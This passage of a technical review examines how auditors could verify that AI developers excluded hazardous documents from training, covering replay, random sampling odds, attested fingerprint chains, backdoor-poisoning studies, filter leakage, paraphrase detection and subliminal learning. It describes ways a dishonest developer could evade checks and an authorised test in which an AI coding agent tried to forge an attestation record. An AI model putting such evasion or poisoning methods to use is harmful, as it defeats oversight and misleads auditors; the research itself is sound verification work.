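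These differences begin in the last digits and grow because each step starts from the result of the previous one. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated a run on the same type of Nvidia chip, they could get identical weights. When they used different types, the weights drifted further apart as training went on.

Because of this noise, replay cannot reveal a hidden document that changes the weights by less than they vary between honest repeats.

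The experiments in *SciCheck* show that a tolerance can accept incomplete training. The verifier replays segments of their own honest run and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error. The error formula divides by the distance the weights moved in the replay, so a segment in which the forger did no training has an error of 1. For a small image classifier whose computations did not repeat exactly, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, the forger carried out only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, and the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

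A few hidden documents would usually change a segment much less than skipping 15 of its 50 steps. In the forging experiments described earlier, replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes changed the result no more than changing the hardware did.

### Making replay exact

To remove the noise, Srivastava and colleagues have the developer compute in 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits, which discards most small differences. The rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one chip may round it up and another down. The developer therefore records which way it rounded these borderline values, and the auditor copies its choices. A dishonest developer could choose some of the roundings to its own advantage, but only to select among models trained on the declared data.

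The method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip. The researchers tested it on an image classifier with 23 million parameters and on a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. With their prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the rounding record took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 corrections from it.

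Exact repeats also make disputes easier to settle. The developer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints, then use binary search to find the first one that differs. With 144 checkpoints, this takes about eight comparisons, after which a judge has to repeat only one segment. However, the auditor must first repeat the whole run. The experiments also did not cover training distributed across many chips, which is how large models are trained.

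Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn achieved exact replay for a training run on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Their model, Open-1B, has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Their software performs every sum in the same order on all supported hardware, and it calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The order of the data doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. Gensyn released the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash for every step covering the batch, weights and optimizer state.

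To audit a step, a single machine does the work of each of the 48 chips in turn. It adds up their results in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and compares the hash. An ordinary PC, a Mac or a computer with a consumer Nvidia card can do this. The results must match to the last bit, so the auditor needs no tolerance. During most of the run, each batch contained 1,152 stretches of text, and replacing one of them would change the hash.

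This exactness slows training. On the full cluster, without hashing, the reproducible software processed 217,500 tokens per second, while optimized standard software processed 1,136,000, or 5.2 times as many. Hashing at every step, as in the actual run, lowered the reproducible software's rate to 169,400, which makes standard software 6.7 times as fast. The cluster's slow network links narrowed the gap because they slowed the standard software more. On a single machine with eight chips, standard software was 6.8 times as fast even without hashing.

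At the measured rates, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and more than two years to repeat the whole run. Gensyn addresses this by having many independent auditors check individual steps. But full checkpoints exist only every 100 steps, so an auditor verifying step 12,350 has to start from step 12,300 and repeat 50 steps, which would take over 12 hours.

The auditors also have to trust Gensyn's proprietary library of fixed-order operations. If it contained a flaw or a hidden instruction, every honest auditor who used it would reproduce the effect.

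### The odds of drawing an altered segment

Exact replay exposes an altered step only if the auditor repeats that step. If m of N segments are false and the auditor draws k of them at random, the probability of missing every false one is

P(miss) = C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a run with 144 segments and an auditor who replays five, this gives:

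| False segments | Chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% |
| 14 | 40% |
| 72 | 97% |

For a 95% chance of drawing a single false segment, the auditor would have to replay 137 of the 144.

The auditor's chance of checking an altered step likewise depends on how many steps the developer alters. Suppose the auditor checks a random 1% of steps. If the developer spreads 250 hazardous documents over 250 steps, the auditor has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, of checking at least one of those steps. If the developer puts all the documents into one step, the chance is 1%. At 5,000 tokens each, all 250 would fit in a single step of the OLMo 2 stage described earlier, which has room for about 400 documents of that length.

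*SciCheck* tested the arithmetic on small networks with up to 500,000 parameters, replaying ten segments of 50 steps each. For forgeries that fabricated 10% of the run, the formula predicted that at most 35% would pass, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of network. A forger who altered only one segment would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the network, mostly because the verifier also trains a reference model for the statistical tests.

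These odds assume that the developer can't see the draws until it has committed to the whole run. If the auditor reveals them after each pass over the data, a cheater will know when the last draw has appeared and can safely falsify the rest of the run. Each segment also has to start from exactly the weights and optimizer state that the previous one ended with. *SciCheck* does not yet require this, so a cheater could commit honest segments from one run and submit the model from another.

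### A fingerprint for every update

Liu and Sharma spare the auditor much of the work by having the developer's machines repeat randomly chosen updates during training. Their software, which builds the chain of fingerprints described earlier, records the result of each update before deciding whether to repeat it, so the developer can't behave honestly only on the updates that will be checked.

The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute, so the software projects each row of each weight matrix onto a fixed set of random orthogonal vectors, which gives a much shorter list of numbers, and then hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that if the projection reduces a row of 1,000 weights to ten numbers, any change that leaves all ten the same must alter at least 11 weights. When the software repeats an update, it compares the projection, the full optimizer state and one randomly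 chosen weight.

The proof gives little protection against a change designed to evade the projection, because the software checks only one weight, which would almost never be among 11 altered weights out of two billion. Training on a hidden document is easier to catch, since it normally changes the optimizer's state too. The researchers tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model while keeping its projection the same, but the projection still revealed all the altered versions they reported.

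Liu and Sharma measured the slowdown reported earlier, at most 1.19 times, on two chips with 1% of updates repeated. Training also used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The software kept the slowdown low partly by doing extra work while the chips waited to exchange data, so it could differ on other systems.

Liu and Sharma compared their system with the memorization tests of Choi and colleagues by substituting, adding and removing training sequences. They plotted the detection rates but didn't list the numbers. Their system detected all three kinds of change almost every time once the amount of altered text reached the range that earlier research had found sufficient to plant a backdoor. The memorization tests had lower detection rates. However, Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly over the run, which is the best case for random replay. A developer that concentrated the same text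 in a few updates would be much harder to catch.

They also consider a developer that repeats the entire run until none of its false updates is selected for checking. Their protocol rejects abandoned attempts, and they estimate that even without that rule the developer would need about 100 attempts. That estimate corresponds to a run with about 460 false updates. If there were only one false update, the developer would almost always succeed on the first attempt.

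The chain can also help an auditor check a claim that certain documents were filtered out of the training data. It stores a short hash of every passage of a set length in the declared data, so an auditor who has the excluded documents can search for them without reading the rest of the data. The search finds only exact matches in batches that the chain lists, so the auditor still needs the random repeats to establish that the list is complete.

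### Whether the attesting program can be trusted

All of this depends on the disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines. It holds the secret keys used to sign the chain and reports whether the repeated updates matched. A developer that extracted the keys or altered the program could sign a record of checks that never took place, and the auditor would see a valid chain.

The disguise makes the keys hard to find. Liu and Sharma make the engineering assumption that the developer can't imitate the program, copy its code or change it without breaking the chain. Part of the program shares a Python session with the developer's own training code, which could modify functions that the checks rely on. The software detects such changes by comparing fingerprints of those functions, a protection the researchers call "best-effort".

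The researchers tested the disguise by asking an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 to produce a valid but false record. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit, and a company or government with a strong motive could have a team of specialists work on it for months. The assumption seems reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, one of the system's intended uses, but weak for a developer that would face serious penalties for a false claim.

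The formal proof assumes a stronger version, in which the program produces cryptographic evidence that it ran correctly. The reported speeds are for the disguised version, so they don't show how fast the stronger one would run. An auditor could also repeat some of the updates on independent hardware, but would need access to the data and the checkpoints.

### Who could replay a frontier run

Open-1B trained on 48 chips, and Liu and Sharma's largest test used two. Leading developers train much larger models on many more chips, and these experiments don't measure how much honest repeats would differ at that scale. If the differences grow, more hidden text can pass unnoticed. Fixed-order arithmetic may also cause a greater slowdown as more machines have to combine their results. Gensyn's method of combining them took 1.13 times as long as the standard one with two machines and 3.54 times as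 long with six, partly because it works best when the number of machines is a power of two.

The auditor also needs suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic if the developer's equipment is proprietary or extremely expensive. If a developer divides a 90-day training run into 144 equal segments, repeating one segment would take 15 hours on the same cluster, but about two months on a cluster with a hundredth of its capacity. Many of the organizations that own large enough clusters are cloud companies or the developer's competitors. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that competing providers could audit each other, but a developer would have to show its weights to a rival.

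An auditor can reduce the work by recomputing only part of the model. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (*Pots*, 2025) replay a single step but calculate new weights only for the last layers, which can take as little as a third of the time of a normal training step. They tested this by adding backdoor examples to fine-tuning batches for four models with roughly 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For three of the models, the final layer alone was enough to detect the change when about 10% of the batch was altered. The fourth needed about 50%, though including a few more layers made detection easier. A few hazardous documents in a batch of a thousand would be far below either level. The method also requires the auditor and the developer to have identical hardware, and it becomes less accurate if the auditor replays several consecutive steps.

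Choi and colleagues propose another way to reduce the auditor's work. The developer repeats a suspicious segment on its own cluster and saves checkpoints at much shorter intervals, and the auditor replays one of the short stretches between them. If the original segment had 1,000 steps and the new checkpoints are ten steps apart, the auditor does a hundredth of the work. A dishonest developer would have to falsify at least one stretch to arrive at the reported weights, but if it falsified only one, the auditor would have a 1% chance of picking it. The developer might also spread the discrepancy over all 100 stretches, which could make it small enough in each to fall within the tolerance.

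Zero-knowledge proofs could make replay unnecessary by letting a developer prove, without revealing the data or the model, that it carried out the declared training. But in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate that even a deployable proof of concept is about three years away.

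## How few documents matter and how few an audit can detect

Memorization checks, distance checks and replay can all miss a small amount of hidden text. How much that matters depends on how few hazardous documents it takes to change what a model can do. Researchers rarely measure this with dangerous material and instead use harmless substitutes, such as planted triggers, invented facts, medical text, and biology questions only indirectly related to weapons.

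### How many documents plant a backdoor

The lowest number of documents that matter comes from research on data poisoning, in which an outsider slips documents into a developer's training data to make the model misbehave. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

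The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The researchers also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned documents again mattered much more than their share of the data. When a large part of each batch was poisoned, the attack needed more documents, perhaps because the model has to learn the behaviour over several steps. A developer that puts all its hidden documents into one step to escape random replay might therefore gain less from them.

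The experiment shows that a few hundred documents can change how a large model behaves, but not that they can teach it a dangerous subject. All 250 documents taught the same backdoor, a simple rule about a phrase that has no other use. A dangerous subject involves many facts and skills, and 250 documents might cover each of them only a few times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

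### How many exposures a fact needs

Experiments with invented facts address the question more directly, because the model can't have learned those facts anywhere else. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted such facts into the training data of 360-million-parameter models and asked the models multiple-choice questions about them. Accuracy rose fastest over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

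Every 1,000 steps, Bordt and Pawelczyk's software measured the probability the model assigned to a set of invented facts and used it to adjust how often those facts appeared in the data that followed. The experiment used 26 million of the run's 210 billion tokens. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about these facts correctly.

Models can learn some facts from far fewer exposures. In *LMEnt* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model learned about 8% of the tested facts that occurred only 1 to 10 times in its training data. A fact counted as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so a few may have been lucky guesses.

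A small model, then, usually does not learn the facts in a document from training on it once, but it can learn some of them. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and none of these experiments used a model near the size of today's leading ones.

### What imperfect filters let through

Filters always miss some documents, so studies of filtering errors show how much a small amount of remaining data affects a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text, the model became much better at predicting Spanish. But 1% of the Spanish text was about 7 million tokens, far more than a handful of documents.

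Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 30 times less computation. When they filtered individual tokens, the factor was 7,000, even though their classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. The medical text that the filter missed did not restore most of the lost ability.

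In the same study, the researchers also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, and the first few additional errors weakened the filter most. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it removed more harmless text. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might still learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that a filter misses.

Removing everything a filter can recognize may not eliminate an ability. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced some unsafe images after training on datasets in which a filter had found none. Images are only a loose analogy for text, but an auditor should not assume that a model trained on honestly filtered data will know nothing about the excluded subject.

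### How much training restores filtered knowledge

Another way to estimate how much text is dangerous is to teach a filtered model the missing subject. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Its stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The models were tested on questions about biology that relates to weapons but is harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their general abilities were unaffected.

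The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the missing subject, making two passes that totaled 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They concluded that the filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to this size. Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as an upper bound on the training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate the cost at under $100. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes whether such comparisons show that filtering makes a model harder to retrain.

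Other experiments also needed a lot of text. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. The model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, or 92 million if the filter had also removed related subjects. For protein models trained without viral proteins, Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost performance for about $80 or less, but they had the removed sequences to train on.

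At 5,000 tokens per document, 85 million tokens is 17,000 documents. These experiments measure how long a filtered model takes to match an unfiltered one on average, but fewer documents could restore part of the knowledge, including a part that matters more than the rest. The filtered model also doesn't always need more training, since the *Deep Ignorance* models could use information about the missing subject when it was in the prompt.

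### The rejected documents as a test list

An auditor who has the documents the filter rejected can measure the model's loss on each one. Without them, the auditor doesn't know what text to look for and has to rely mainly on the distance check and replay.

The distance check can hardly detect a small number of documents. At 5,000 tokens each, 250 documents come to 1.25 million tokens, or 0.06% of an OLMo 2 segment. In the Pythia simulation described earlier, the check missed an addition of about 3% in two out of three segments. Replay could reveal the 250 documents only if the auditor happened to repeat steps that included them and hardware noise did not hide the difference.

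Domain spillover might help an auditor who has other documents on the same subject and a reference model trained on all the declared data. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 60.8 million tokens of inserted papers improved predictions of other papers by 0.0421 nats per token. If the gain were proportional to the amount of text, 250 papers would produce a gain of about 0.0009 nats per token. Banaei and colleagues do not claim that it is proportional, and the results for smaller groups in their experiment did not fit that pattern.

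A list of rejected documents is much more useful, but a dishonest developer could leave out the ones it trained on. To prevent this, an auditor could require the developer to hash both the unfiltered collection and the filter before training. The auditor could then run the filter again and see whether it rejects the same documents. This takes little compute compared with replaying the training. The full *Deep Ignorance* filter took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

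Cautious filters produce very long lists. If a filter removes 8.42% of a collection of 100 million documents, the list has 8.4 million entries. Many of these will be harmless. Shilov and colleagues report that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. An auditor could use the classifier's scores to test the most hazardous documents first, since a cheating developer would probably want those most.

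A trace of the rejected documents can also have an innocent explanation. Copies of some of them may have passed the filter, so the auditor should search the declared data for matching passages. The developer may also have trained on them as a safety measure. *DETER* (2026) uses filtered-out medical text during training to push the model away from medical knowledge. Shilov and colleagues train on the unwanted text but confine most of what the model learns from it to certain weights, which they later set to zero. With that method, an intermediate checkpoint could show clear memorization even though the final model had lost most of the knowledge. A developer that uses either method should declare it, and the auditor would then have to test whether the developer used the documents only in that way.

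### An illustration with 250 documents

The OLMo 2 measurements allow a rough estimate of what an auditor with such a list could detect. Suppose the filter rejected 100,000 documents, the developer secretly trained on 250 of them, once each, and the auditor tests all 100,000.

If the auditor judges each document separately, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the test catches 3.8% of the 250, or about 10. It also flags about 1,000 documents that the developer never used. An honest developer's list would also produce about 1,000 flags, and that number typically varies by about 30 by chance. The auditor therefore can't detect the 10 correct flags from the total, or tell them apart from the false ones.

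The auditor can instead average over the whole list. One exposure raised a document's score by 0.0221 nats on average, so 250 exposures among 100,000 documents raise the average by

0.0221 × 250 / 100,000 ≈ 0.000055

The standard deviation between pairs was 0.0309, so the standard error of an average over 100,000 pairs is

0.0309 / √100,000 ≈ 0.000098

The average shifts by about 0.6 standard errors. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this shift about 14% of the time. An 80% chance of detection requires a shift of 2.49 standard errors, which would take about 1,100 trained documents.

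The result is very different if the auditor has good reason to suspect particular documents, for instance because an employee named them. If the developer trained on all of them, 13 matched pairs are enough for the same 80% chance. If it trained on only half, the auditor needs about 50 pairs, and if it trained on a tenth, about 1,200. The unused documents dilute the signal, so the number of pairs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the fraction used.

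This is an illustration, not a prediction for a real audit. It assumes that:

- a single exposure has the same effect as in one training stage of a one-billion-parameter model;
- the auditor tests the model at the end of that stage and has a reference model trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the hidden documents;
- each of the 100,000 documents has a matched non-member;
- pairs vary independently, and untrained pairs vary as much as the pairs in the experiment did;
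- the hazardous documents behave like the experiment's mixture of papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts.

The rejected list and the comparison set would have to match extremely closely. In the OLMo 2 experiment, spillover raised the scores of unused papers by 0.0314 nats more than those of unused Wikipedia pages. If the rejected list had a share of papers 0.2 percentage points higher than the comparison set, and a share of Wikipedia pages 0.2 points lower, their average scores would differ by 0.00006 nats. That difference is as large as the effect of the 250 hidden documents, and testing more documents would not remove it.

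In another respect, the illustration may be too pessimistic. Much of the variation between pairs arose because the researchers had inserted thousands of documents, which affected unused documents unevenly. Between two official runs that differed only in data order, the scores of unused documents varied by 0.0075. If a real audit had only that much noise, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting about 380 trained documents and about a 50% chance of detecting 250.

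### What would move the threshold

In general, the number of trained documents needed is

k = 2.49 × (σ / δ) × √N

where N is the length of the list, δ is the average effect of training on a document, and σ is the standard deviation between pairs. With the OLMo 2 figures, k is about 3.5 times the square root of N. The table applies the same formula to other conditions that Banaei and colleagues measured and to lists of other lengths.

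| Conditions | Trained documents needed |
|---|---|
| The illustration above | 1,100 |
| Scores adjusted for each document's token-level noise | 760 |
| Checkpoint from before the stage as the reference model | 2,900 |
| Papers only, used once | 1,300 |
| Papers only, used four times each | 370 |
| Papers only, used eight times each | 190 |
| Early exposure, tested at the next checkpoint | 290 |
| A list of 5,000 documents | 250 |
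| A list of 8.4 million documents | 10,000 |

Repetition helps the auditor most. If the developer trained on 250 papers eight times each, the average over the list would probably reveal them, and most of the papers would also be detectable individually. With 32 copies of each paper, the test detected all 40 papers.

A checkpoint saved soon after exposure helps if the developer used the documents early in the stage, when the learning rate was high. It gives almost no advantage for documents used late in the stage. The figure of 290 assumes that all the exposures fell within one segment, that the variation between pairs was no larger at that checkpoint than at the end, and that the auditor knows which checkpoint to test. Testing all 24 checkpoints while keeping the overall false-alarm risk at 5% would raise the figure to about 430.

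Shortening the list helps only if the hidden documents remain on it. An auditor could divide the 100,000 documents into 20 subjects of 5,000 each and test every subject separately. If all the hidden documents belonged to one subject, about 360 would be enough for the auditor to detect them, after correcting for the 20 tests. If the developer spread them evenly across the subjects, dividing the list would make them harder to detect.

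### Between a backdoor and a body of knowledge

The 250 documents that planted a backdoor are far fewer than the 1,100 in the illustration. *Deep Ignorance* used 24,453 documents for fine-tuning, more than 20 times the illustration's number, so an auditor with the right list would probably detect them even after a single pass. Without the list, detection would depend on how the developer spread them out. Two passes over these documents equal about 15% of one OLMo 2 segment, which the distance check might detect if they were all in that segment. Spread evenly over the whole stage, they would make up only 0.6% of each segment, less than any addition that the check has been shown to detect.

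The uncertain range is a few hundred to a few thousand hazardous documents. The experiments with invented facts suggest that a small model would need to be trained on most facts many times to learn them, and exact repetition makes documents easier to detect. A developer could avoid exact repetition by using many different documents that contain the same facts, or by rewriting a few documents many times.

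If a developer filters a collection 100 times as large, the list of rejected documents becomes about 100 times as long, and the number of them the developer must train on before an audit can detect it grows tenfold. In the poisoning experiments, the number of documents needed to change the model's behaviour hardly grew with scale. If hazardous knowledge followed the same pattern, which nobody has shown, the gap between the number of documents that matter and the number an audit can detect would widen as training runs get larger.

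## Whether rewritten, translated or synthetic versions of excluded text are detected

The estimates so far assume that a cheating developer trained on the excluded documents word for word. A memorization score measures the loss on one particular string of tokens, but a model can learn the same content from many different strings. For example, training on the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work" makes "1932" more probable after "The bridge opened in". A paraphrase might read "Builders spent eight years on the bridge, and traffic first crossed it in 1932." A model trained only on the paraphrase may learn the same facts while its loss on the original sentence hardly changes.

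Different wording also gets past searches for exact matches, including hash comparisons and the passage search in Liu and Sharma's system.

### How much of the trace carries over

Even a change of format weakens the trace. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX markup and compared them with text extracted from the PDFs of held-out papers. This comparison failed a basic check because the control model's scores already separated the two groups, with an AUC of 0.84. Scoring both papers of each pair in the same format removed the problem. In an exploratory analysis of 271 pairs, training on a paper's LaTeX source had 0.35 times as much effect on its PDF text as on the LaTeX itself (95% interval 0.10 to 0.53).

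Because the effect is weaker when an auditor tests the wrong format, the auditor would need about 100 matched pairs instead of 13 if the variation between pairs stayed the same. At the ends of the interval, the number would be about 44 or 1,200. An auditor can avoid this loss by testing each document in every format the developer might have used.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much copies with changed words make the original passage easier to detect. They further trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on data containing artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of each. They then worked out how many exact copies would have made the original equally easy to detect. If ten altered copies have the same effect as two exact ones, each counts as 0.2 of an exact copy.

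| How the copies differ from the original | Value of one copy |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The paraphrase results come from GPT-Neo, one of the four models. Shared tokens seem to explain most of these results. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared the most four-token sequences with the originals (about 29 on average, against 8 for Llama's) and also left the strongest trace. Replacing 15% of the tokens at random, which badly distorts the meaning, still gave a value of 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases. The researchers caution that larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning.

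These values probably overstate how well the test detects paraphrases. The training data always included the original passage, so the experiment measured how much paraphrases reinforce a text the model has also seen verbatim. The effect might be smaller in a model trained only on paraphrases.

### When a near-copy looks like the document

A test can also wrongly flag excluded text because the model trained on other versions of it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* describes tests on news articles, which often appear on many sites in slightly different versions. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on other versions of the articles but not on the articles themselves. A test designed for a 1% false-positive rate then flagged 99.7% of the unused articles as training data.

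Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the originals caused far fewer false positives than natural near-copies did. A simple loss-based test, with a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, had a false positive rate of 88% for near-copies and 10% for paraphrases. So after a single exposure, the paraphrases had only a slight effect on the model's loss on the originals. In a separate experiment, a GPT-2 model made several passes over its data, and the test could tell whether the model had trained on paraphrases of a text (AUC of 0.89).

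In an audit of filtering, a positive result therefore means that the model trained on either the document or very similarly worded text, which the developer may have declared. Removing near-duplicates from the training data doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because versions just below the similarity threshold still caused false positives in over 90% of cases.

In a test with eight near-copies of each text, training the reference models on four of them instead of one cut the false-positive rate from 70% to 6%. A reference model trained on all the declared data would account for every declared near-copy, but the auditor still couldn't tell whether any remaining gain came from the excluded document or from an undeclared version of it.

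### What models learn from paraphrases and translations

A model can learn facts from paraphrases even if it doesn't memorize the original wording. *Hubble* trained two models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on paraphrased biographies of invented people, using a new paraphrase for each repetition. When given an original biography with one detail missing and a list of candidates, the larger model chose the correct detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. When the question supplied only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many repetitions. The smaller model could not produce the details in its own words.

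The result was different for test questions. Developers try to keep public benchmark questions out of training data, often by searching for shared sequences of words, such as the 13-word sequences used for GPT-3. Shilov and colleagues note that these searches miss near-copies, which could inflate a model's score. But the two *Hubble* models, which had also trained on rephrased questions and answers from the benchmark MMLU, scored no better than chance on the original questions. Rephrased material that passes an overlap filter therefore doesn't always raise scores. Both models were small, though, and similar models that hadn't trained on the rephrased questions also score close to chance on MMLU.

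The evidence on translation is less direct. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) reports attempts to make models reveal email addresses and Twitter handles from their training data. Paraphrasing the English prompt cut the number of successes to between a quarter and a third, and translating the paraphrase cut it to about a tenth. These results suggest that recall depends heavily on wording. Because the experiments changed only the prompt, they don't measure how well a model would predict an English document after training on its translation.

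### Training on another model's output

Model-written text can be harder to test than human text. Banaei and colleagues inserted 200 artificial texts, including model-written passages and random tokens. The average effect was more than twice as large as for ordinary documents, but the AUC was only 0.645. Scores for the model-written and random texts varied so much between independent runs that the researchers left the whole group out of their main results.

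Model-written text can also carry hidden traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment that introduced "subliminal learning". Researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on those numbers, it named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often.

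Gisler and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model rejected paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning. Compared with students of a neutral teacher, students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often when the teacher had been told to love dolphins, and eagles 11 points more often when it had been told to love eagles. The effect was small or uncertain for three other animals. Training on sentences that insulted dolphins still raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points.

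Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. It also largely disappeared when the conversation's opening instructions differed from those used in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

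However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, by a median of 35 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% of students did, by a median of 2.5 points.

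These experiments all concern simple preferences. They do not show that a student can learn a laboratory procedure from unrelated numbers, which would require far more information. A more likely problem for a filtering claim is a teacher that trained on the excluded documents and writes openly about their subject. The student could learn the content while the developer truthfully says that the student never trained on the documents themselves.

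Some training methods pass on information that isn't in the text. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, a student model generated the text and a teacher model supplied a probability for every possible next token. The student learned to match those probabilities and acquired the teacher's favourite animal, although the researchers had screened the text for references to that animal. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts. A training record that lists only the text would omit most of what the student learned from.

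### What an honest record has to show

Developers usually have legitimate reasons for training on rewritten text. They now routinely have models turn web pages into cleaner prose, summaries, or questions and answers, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes synthetic data as becoming central to the training of leading models. This makes a claim such as "we removed these documents" ambiguous. If a model rewrote a hazardous page before the filter ran, the filter might remove the original and keep the rewritten version. A model can also add details from its own training when it rewrites a harmless page.

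The record therefore has to show where each synthetic document came from. To make that checkable, it would need to contain:

- a hash of every source document that the generating model received, including any examples in its prompt;
- the exact version of the generating model, ideally with a hash of its weights;
- the full prompt, the settings and the random seed;
- the filter's decision on both the source and the result;
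- the generating model's own training data, or a statement that the developer doesn't know it;
- the teacher's probabilities, or the means to recompute them, if the student trained on them.

With this information, an auditor could search the list of sources for excluded documents, even if the final text shares no wording with them. The entry on the generating model's own data matters because testing that model may not show what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents with the same kind of statement at either the beginning or the end. The teachers had about equally strong preferences, but those trained with the statements at the end passed on the preference much more strongly. If the generating model learned from synthetic text, the record also has to cover how that text was made.

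A developer could still list a harmless source for a text that came from a hazardous one. To check for this, the auditor could pick synthetic documents at random and regenerate them from the recorded source, prompt and seed. The result might not match exactly, because rounding differences may change a word and everything after it. If it doesn't match, the auditor could measure how well the generating model predicts the recorded text when given the stated source, and compare this with how well it does when given other sources. Neither check is possible if the generating model belongs to another company that has since withdrawn it.

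### Other ways to look for rewritten text

An auditor could compare meanings instead of words. Software can convert each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and search the declared data for close matches to the excluded documents. This would find many paraphrases and translations, but also lawful biology texts on the same subjects, so someone would have to read the matches. The search can't find text that the developer left out of the record. It also wouldn't detect traits transmitted through data like that in the subliminal experiments. Researchers are developing other tools for this. Hadley and Gultepe found that the weight changes produced by such data correlate with the teacher's hidden trait, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identified and prevented the transfer of traits in its tests.

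Copyright owners can also plant unusual sequences in their work and later test whether a model has memorized them. In *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), ten exact copies of a 100-token sequence gave an AUC of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each of nine of the copies lowered the AUC to 0.87, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68. A single copy gave 0.59. These marks survive small edits, but the study did not test full rewriting, and a model that rewrites a page might drop an odd sequence. Marks made of invented facts might last better, judging by the *Hubble* biographies. Either kind of mark has to be in the text before the developer collects it.

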